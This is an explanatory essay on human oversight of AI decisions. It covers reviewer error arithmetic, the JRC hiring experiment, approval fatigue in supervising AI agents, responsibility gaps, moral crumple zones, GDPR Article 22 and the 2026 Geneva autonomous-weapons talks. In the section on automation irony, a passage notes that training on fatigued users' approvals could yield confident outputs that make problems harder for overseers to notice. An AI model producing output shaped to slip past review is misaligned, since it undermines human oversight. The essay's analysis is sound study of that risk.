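Suppose a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and a human reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the system gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 100 of them but wrongly overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, which leaves 394 errors. The error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%.

To find the break-even point, subtract the final error from e. The reviewer's net benefit is ed − (1 − e)f, which is positive only if

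f < ed/(1 − e)

In the example, the limit is 0.01/0.98, or about 1% of correct decisions. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to keep wrong overrides to about 2% of correct decisions. The table shows how the same reviewer, who catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions, affects more and less accurate systems.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of correct decisions the reviewer could override before doing harm |
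|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.05% |

The reviewer removes more than a third of a poor system's errors but multiplies an excellent system's errors by about thirty. A bank that keeps the same checks while its software improves might not notice when the checks start adding more errors than they remove.

In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, only 100 of 394 were. The bank can estimate this share by auditing a sample of overrides, even without knowing e, d or f.

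Such audits are harder when nobody can tell what would have happened without the human override. Campbell (2026) reported one such override in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The override does not establish that the software would have avoided the crash.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. With the figures above, a reviewer is still worth having if an uncorrected error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong override. This difference in harm helps to explain why Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing and border control. If each checker performed like the reviewer above and their mistakes were independent, false matches would fall from 2% to 0.5% of cases, but the checkers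 would wrongly reject correct matches in 5.8% of cases. This is worthwhile if a false match leads to a wrongful arrest and a rejected match only leads to further enquiries.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the part of applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they would do a job. They also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to return, as a measure of whether they would repay a loan.

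The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind considered gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, and asked each to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Those with advice could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers had told them whether relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

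The professionals did not follow the advice very often, and they followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but people with advice earned no more than those without it.

The models' advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With a generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with a model as without one.

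Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. The professionals rarely followed the advice, but they did so often enough to tilt the overall results, even though they could override it. Oversight failed in two ways, since people rejected much of the useful advice and absorbed some of the bias.

The incentives may explain part of the result. The generic models were about 91–92% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, so a professional who disapproved of discrimination could still expect to earn more by following the generic models. Real employers create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions turned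 out well.

Other professionals, including the analysts in Anthropic's randomised trial, have been much more willing to accept a machine's advice. The analysts relied on an agent that helped do the work, whereas the recruiters and bankers were judging people and may have trusted themselves more to do that. An overseer's willingness to disagree with a machine in one job is therefore a poor guide to what overseers will do in another.

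### Forecasts and medical scans

People can make a model's answers less accurate even without a conflict over fairness. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's maths test scores from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources gave almost identical estimates.

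When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them less. The students had no special expertise and little information for spotting a bad estimate, so experts with better evidence might do better.

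Doctors have expertise, but they face the same difficulty. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a study of lung scans in which experienced radiologists diagnosed about 60% of cases correctly and an AI system about 80%. It cites this as one of many studies, in fields from baggage screening to face matching, in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The usual reason is that people cannot tell when the AI is wrong. They also tend to underestimate its accuracy and feel a need to contribute.

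This is an argument against routine overrides, not against doctors using AI, since the doctors improved with its help. Radiologists can also trust a machine too much. In an older mammography study, incorrect output from a computer aid led them to miss cancers. Hospitals therefore have to watch for both too little trust and too much, and trying to reduce one could increase the other.

Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) in about 28% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI before the centres adopted it, and in about 22% of those they performed without AI afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

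### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation, and the less prepared they are to step in when they are most needed. A clerk who checks 200 payments a day comes across four errors a day if the software gets 2% wrong, but only about one a week if it gets 0.1% wrong.

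Less vigilant reviewers can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a clerk catches half of the errors in a system with a 2% error rate and wrongly overrides 0.5% of its correct decisions. The final error rate is 1.49%. A new version then halves the system's error rate to 1%, but the clerk relaxes and catches only a tenth of the errors, while still wrongly overriding 0.5% of correct decisions. The final error rate falls only to 1.40%, which is higher than the software's error rate without the clerk.

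Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can properly review them, and the person supervising it also has their own work to do. Constant requests for approval cause "approval fatigue", and people stop looking closely at what they approve. The agent also takes over the tasks that would have maintained their skills.

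Researchers describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train many models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them without any developer intending it, and the next users will find problems even harder to notice.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. That is fairly direct evidence of weak supervision. For the decline in people's abilities, they rely more on users' own reports, research into other kinds of automation, and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with language models. Writing an essay with AI is a form of delegation, so the study provides little evidence on whether supervision itself causes the decline.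 Testing the same supervisors before and after several months of working with agents would provide more direct evidence.

Some critics expect people to adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Anthropic's data offer this view some support, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine only have to judge the documents it returns, whereas people using an agent must authorise its actions while it runs. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Their reply is convincing about the workload but less convincing about lasting damage to people's skills, because some of their own remedies would work only if practice can preserve those skills.

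Another objection is that better-aligned models will need less supervision. The break-even formula partly supports this, because an ordinary reviewer does more harm than good once a system makes very few mistakes. But a check that prevents a rare disaster may still be worth many wrong overrides. Mitchell and colleagues add that training on users' preferences cannot replace supervision if those users have stopped paying attention.

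### Remedies

One remedy is to review fewer decisions. In the earlier example, a bank's software decided 10,000 payments and got 100 wrong, 91 of them among the 1,000 payments it had flagged as doubtful. If a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions, reviewing every payment would raise the number of errors from 100 to 347, while reviewing only the flagged payments would cut it to about 82. This gain depends on the software flagging the right cases. In-Mind recommends a similar arrangement, in which the AI passes a case to a person when it is unsure or when the person is known to be good at cases of that kind.

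Other remedies are meant to make people think before they agree with the machine. A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the machine's, which should keep the reviewer from anchoring on its answer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, and requiring explicit checks before an agent takes a consequential step. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. With an accurate system, people who have already committed to an answer may also become more willing to override the machine's correct one.

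Better explanations may do little to improve human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can themselves be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, yet they earned no more than those who received no advice. In-Mind suggests giving people simpler information, such as whether the AI's confidence is low, medium or high.

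Employers can also address the causes of poor oversight by changing the job. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would also have someone who does not benefit from an agent's work approve it, and would drop productivity targets that punish careful review. They call for more research to evaluate these proposals. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but its experiment did not test such feedback.

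Employers can measure an overseer's performance more easily than they can predict which remedy will improve it. They can plant errors and count how many the overseer catches, and audit a sample of overrides to see how many were right. The results will be rough at first. If a clerk catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they may also make the clerk more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the checks. A clerk who fears for their job has a reason to look for planted errors, which may not resemble the real ones.

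## Who answers for the harm, and which decisions should stay with people

A bank that gives a clerk 48 seconds to check each payment can still blame the clerk for missed errors, fairly or not. Some philosophers think that with certain machines, it would be unfair to blame anyone for the harm they cause. They call this a responsibility gap, and some conclude that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to such machines, even accurate ones. Others deny the gap exists, or think a company or an officer can fill it.

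### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article on machines that keep learning while people use them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Their combined argument has five steps.

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and foresaw it, or should have foreseen it.
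2. When a learning system acts on its own, nobody who built or used it has that control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot be to blame, because it is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for the harm.
5. Yet some of these harms call for blame.

Sparrow added that an army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, said that society cannot do without learning systems, because simpler programs cannot manage the tasks involved (quoted in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024, *Artificial agents*).

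### A bombed bus and a blameless crash

Suppose a commander releases drones to destroy enemy trucks. One drone misclassifies a bus full of civilians as a truck and attacks it. Now suppose a driverless car has passed every test that its maker and the regulator could reasonably devise. A rare combination of low sun and wet road hides a cyclist from its sensors, and the car kills her.

Most philosophers accept that blame requires control and foresight, but a person can have that control before the harm occurs, as a drunk driver does. The commander had no control over the drone during the attack, but did decide whether to release it, where, and against which targets.

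The claim that nobody has foresight is the weakest step in the case of the bus. Nobody could predict that a drone would attack this particular bus, but responsibility normally requires foreseeing only the kind of harm. If tests showed that the drones misidentify one target in 200, and the commander sends them against 400 targets, the commander should expect about two mistakes. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attack may still be justified if it is important enough and no safer means exist, but the dispute is then about whether the risk was acceptable.

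The commander might not know the weapon's error rate, because the battlefield differs from the test range. That makes the mistake harder to foresee, but releasing a weapon without knowing its error rate may itself be reckless. The mistake is truly unforeseeable only if everyone took reasonable care to find out how the weapon would behave and it still did something no test had suggested.

The car's maker did take that care. It knew, as a bus company does, that a large fleet would eventually kill somebody, but running such a risk is not wrong if the risk is low enough. So nobody is to blame for the cyclist's death. The argument fails here at its last step, because the death does not call for blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this kind of accident to a sober, careful driver crashing because the sun is in her eyes.

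Should anyone be blamed for the deaths of the civilians on the bus? Sparrow argued that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. That comparison is fair for his own example, a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It is less fair for the bus, because a soldier who kills civilians by mistake after taking reasonable precautions has usually committed no war crime.

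Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call comparing such a machine to an adult the "anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks something is wrong when a toddler escapes blame. Their analogy still leaves room to blame people, however, since anyone who gave a toddler a loaded gun would be to blame for what followed.

Sparrow defended the remaining claim, that machines cannot be to blame, by arguing that a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Language models can now discuss moral reasons at length, but researchers have not shown that those reasons reliably govern what the models do. Even if a future machine met that standard, blaming it would probably give the families on the bus little satisfaction.

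### Who could fill the gap

Some philosophers accept that a responsibility gap can open but think that people can close it. One proposal is to blame an organisation as a whole. The philosopher David Copp imagined a case in which every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification for their own part in a wrong. He found it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concluded that the organisation must be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that some organisations may respond only to their own interests and not to moral reasons. Such an organisation would not be a moral agent, however much the public wanted someone to blame. Courts can still fine a company without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

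Another proposal is to agree beforehand on who will answer for any harm. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to cars. It makes a company answerable to the regulator for how an approved car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while it does so.

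The EU has widened the financial side of this. Under a directive it adopted in 2024, software makers must pay for injuries that defects in their products cause, whether or not they were negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. (A car that met every reasonable standard may not count as defective, so insurance would still have to cover a crash like the cyclist's.)

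A person or company can accept liability without being to blame. A company may compensate a family for a crash that wasn't its fault, and Champagne and Tonkens' officer may have done no more than sign a form. Some victims will find this a poor substitute for identifying a wrongdoer. But liability gives the company a reason to prevent the next crash, and stops it from profiting by passing the cost of its errors on to others.

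### Whether the gap exists at all

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. They conclude that blame can be attributed whenever it is fitting, so no case can meet the definition.

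The argument is valid, but its second premise is open to doubt. Someone who wronged a friend seems to have a reason to apologise even after the friend has died. Defenders of the premise could answer that the real reason is to do the nearest possible thing, such as apologising to the family. Believers in the gap can avoid the argument more easily by giving up the word "fitting" and saying that some harms leave people reasonably expecting an answer from someone that nobody can give. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other useful definitions exist.

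Their explanation of why people see gaps is more persuasive. People are too quick to assume that a terrible outcome means somebody did wrong, as they might after the cyclist's death. They also look for a culprit only at the scene. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators. In one of their examples, a factory machine injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because the safety officers and facility managers were supposed to install the missing safety measures and are therefore indirectly to blame.

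Others worry that companies could exploit a gap in responsibility, keeping the profits from automation while nobody answers for its harms. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so. This reply addresses deliberate schemes, but it helps less when a harm results from dozens of small oversights, each too minor to deserve much blame. Large organisations probably go wrong more often through such oversights than through deliberate schemes.

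### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the debate had treated several problems as one. They distinguished four gaps, which are illustrated in the table using the example of a welfare system that wrongly stops a family's payments.

| Gap | What is missing | In the welfare case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame or punish | The family loses its home, but every official followed the procedure |
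| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own part in what happened | The caseworker cannot tell the family, or herself, why she closed the file |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from those who hold public power | The minister refers questions to the supplier, which cites trade secrets |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm beforehand | Engineers expect officials to catch errors, and officials expect the engineers to have removed them |

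A remedy for one gap may not help with another. A detailed log of the system's decisions could help a court identify who was to blame, but it would not make the engineers think about claimants while writing the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrusted single technical or legal fixes, and proposed meaningful human control to address all four gaps together.

They also pointed out that such gaps do not depend on machine learning. The software in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, for example, did little more than take a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back, and claimants had to find old payslips to show that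 they owed nothing. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, since anyone who understood averaging could have foreseen the errors. Some people were probably culpable, but the larger failures were that claimants could not get an explanation and that officials who might have stopped the scheme did not.

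### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a *control gap*. By their definition, an agent has a control gap if the control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its designers can still make it imitate moral control, for instance by making it slow down near a school.

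They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes other people to more danger than is morally acceptable, and a sober, careful driver has none, even if she has an accident. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. Tiredness is part of being human, so people forgive some of the mistakes it causes, but they need not forgive a similar weakness that engineers could have removed.

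The idea of a control gap is more practical than the older idea because engineers and regulators can look for a control gap before anyone is harmed, while investigators can ask who is to blame only afterward. Uber's test car had a control gap on every road where people might cross away from a crosswalk, even on trips when it hit nobody.

The people who make and permit such machines have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a "duty of moral control". Manufacturers must build the machine well, local governments shape the roads, and regulators must decide where the machine may operate, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. If those who have this duty neglect it and somebody dies, they are the ones to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a gap: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety, and controlling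 it by social means.

The concept is only as clear as the idea of acceptable risk, and the account of that idea is nearly circular. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, but whether an accident was blameless often depends on whether the risk was acceptable. A regulator would need an independent standard, such as a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. Spreading the duty over so many enablers also lets each assume that another has dealt with the problem.

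Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, later split the concept in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. If the drone that attacked the bus kept no record, investigators might never learn whether the cause was a damaged sensor, bad training data or a reckless order. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed, as when a commander notices the bus but has no way to recall the drones. Better records would help with the epistemic gap, but they would not give the commander a way to recall the drones.

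With this revision, the dispute seems partly about wording. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, warned that autonomous weapons would make responsibility for errors "harder to establish". A philosopher who thinks responsibility gaps are impossible could agree, since someone may be responsible even when it is hard to establish who.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

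The opposite mistake is to put too much blame on one person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

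One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious errors and stalled the plane. But reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots.

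The aftermath of the crash in Tempe followed a similar pattern. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had made the decisions about braking and, a few months before the crash, had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

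Vasquez was streaming a television show, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's idea can still apply when the operator is partly at fault, as long as their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. A rough test is to ask how most people would have done in the same seat. If many of them would have stopped watching the road after weeks of uneventful driving, replacing the operator will prevent few crashes, but changing the job might prevent many.

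A law that requires human oversight can accidentally create moral crumple zones. If a bank appoints a clerk to approve its software's decisions, it can blame the clerk when something goes wrong, even if the clerk had no real chance of catching the error. This would seem to close a responsibility gap, and the bank would have less reason to fix the software.

### Responsibility and dignity as reasons to keep a person

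The simplest reason to leave decisions to people is that somebody must be able to answer for them. A working paper from the weapons talks, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), praised a draft text for "maintaining human responsibility and accountability" through human judgement and control suited to the context. As the crumple zone suggests, leaving a decision to a person works only if that person has real control. The argument is also for making someone answerable, and a company or ministry can be answerable without approving every decision, so the UK's approach may be enough for driverless cars.

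A further objection is that letting machines kill people violates human dignity. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quoted a Red Cross expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations." On this view, a soldier about to kill can recognise a fellow human being and hold fire, while a machine only matches a pattern. More accurate software would not answer this objection, which applies even when the machine picks a lawful target.

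Critics can reply that an artillery shell does not recognise anybody either, and that gunners seldom see the people they kill. Supporters could say that the gunners decided to fire at a particular place at a particular time. But the commander in the drone example also made a decision, and a drone limited to a small area and a short flight time may leave less undecided than a long bombardment. The difference is one of degree and depends on how much the person knew about who would die.

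People still disagree about how much dignity should count. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, some people would still object to using it, while others would think it wrong not to use it. The dignity argument gives no reason to object to a system that shoots down missiles, and it is weaker against automated lending because human officials have long judged applicants by a score.

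### The right to be heard

People who are about to lose a payment or a job often know something that is not in the file, such as the hospital stay in the welfare example, so giving them a chance to speak can make the decision more accurate. Many people also think an authority owes a hearing to anyone it is about to harm, whether or not the hearing changes the result. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them.

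Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

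The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an employer could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities have advised that token review does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the staff involved had done little more than a symbolic check.

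In another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a score that is formally only a recommendation can fall under Article 22. This is a sensible answer to the problem in Anthropic's trial, where analysts usually chose the option the agent favoured. But it is harder to apply than a rule about who makes the final choice, because someone has to measure how heavily lenders rely on the score.

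It is less obvious that a hearing needs a human listener. A program could accept the hospital records, reconsider the case and restore the payment within a minute, at any hour. If the purpose of a hearing is accuracy, that might be better than waiting six weeks for an official. But a hearing does need a person if its purpose is to reach someone who can make an exception the rules don't provide for and then answer for it.

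Article 22 has wide exceptions, so in practice it often works as a right to appeal to a person after a machine has decided. That suits decisions about a loan or a suspended account. It would be useless to the passengers on the bus because any appeal would come too late, which is one reason to treat irreversible decisions differently.

### Unpredictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies most heavily on a different argument about weapons. A bullet has a predictable path, but the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

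This matters legally as well as morally. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. A commander who cannot estimate what a weapon will hit cannot weigh the expected harm against the gain, so using it may be unlawful even if, by luck, it kills no civilians.

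The paper also warns that "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same input, makes the problem far worse. Randomness is probably not the main trouble, since the odds of a random process can be known exactly, as with dice, and a deterministic image classifier can still fail unexpectedly when the enemy changes the colour of its trucks. A commander needs to know how often the weapon errs under the conditions in which it will be used. Better testing could establish this for some weapons and places, so this argument, unlike the one from dignity, weakens as the technology improves.

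Two papers from 2025 extended this concern to AI in general. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, by Tosin Adewumi and colleagues, gave twelve arguments for the claim in its title and responded to six counterarguments.

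Both papers address an extreme form of autonomy. Mitchell and her colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. Adewumi and colleagues define it as a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Software that blocks payments fits neither definition, so a reader could accept both papers' conclusions and still let the bank automate that decision. The premise that risk grows with autonomy also has exceptions. If a human reviewer makes an accurate system's results worse, removing the reviewer would give the system more autonomy and lower the risk.

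### When keeping a person costs lives

A simple objection to all these arguments is that if a machine would kill fewer people than the humans it replaces, more people will die if humans stay in charge. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year and driverless cars would cause 60. Banning driverless cars would then mean 40 more deaths a year. Perhaps someone could be held responsible for most of the 100 deaths and for none of the 60, but few people would choose the 100 if they didn't know whether they would be among the dead.

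For cars this objection is strong, and Waymo's crash record suggests that it is no longer hypothetical. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars onto US roads when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, the earlier start saved more lives.

Ronald Arkin, whose design for constrained weapons was an early attempt at machine ethics, has made a similar case for robots in war. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and it does not act from fear or revenge. He argued that if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, there would be a moral reason to use it.

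A lower error rate is less certain to reduce deaths in war, because an army may attack more often when attacks put fewer of its soldiers at risk. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit civilians by mistake in 5% of them, which makes 50 mistaken attacks. An autonomous weapon makes this mistake in only 3% of attacks, but because it puts no soldiers at risk, the army carries out 2,000 attacks and makes 60 mistakes. In general, if people err at a rate h and the machine at a rate m, the machine reduces the number of mistakes only if the number of attacks grows by a factor of less than h/m, here 5/3. Driverless cars could have a milder version of this effect, since cheap rides may increase traffic.

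Evidence on how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target is scarce because armies seldom publish it. Driverless cars are easier to assess because they travel on public roads, where other people can count their crashes. An enemy will also try to raise a weapon's error rate, whereas people in ordinary traffic don't try to make driverless cars crash.

The Red Cross paper responds to claims of more humane weapons by pointing to recent wars, in which advanced technology has accompanied "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". Those wars are a fair reason to doubt promises of precision, but they are weak evidence about autonomy, because people chose most of the targets and may have accepted the destruction.

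Rules short of a total ban can also keep people in charge. The Red Cross wants to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. A system that defends a ship against missiles, where a human would be too slow, could still be allowed. The prohibition on targeting people is most open to the objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that had proved more careful than soldiers.

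### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The Red Cross and many campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block it.

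It is hard to establish how much armies already use these weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Campaigners say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. Both may be right, because an outsider who sees the wreckage usually cannot tell whether a person approved the attack.

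In early September, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as a basis for rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the US and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international law, and Washington wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that negotiators had substantially weakened the text in the last hours of bargaining.

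Next, in October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a set of rules. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a binding agreement and had set a deadline of 2026.

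Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, while large arms producers including the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. In October, 163 countries had voted for negotiations, so some governments apparently want talks without yet committing to a treaty. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. In РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian, diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberate delay but thought the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept.

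The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* reported that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028. The Turkish channel A News reported that they will recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Until then, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others.

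Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The members have at least agreed, for the first time, to write a text. But the countries that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028, and the mandate gives them no new reason to agree.

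Some observers and former officers therefore want talks outside the convention, so that no single country would have a veto. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions in a similar way, and the Red Cross considers both successes. The US and Russia joined neither, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could bind willing countries sooner, but the states that develop many of the weapons would probably not join.

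## Which safety questions experts put first

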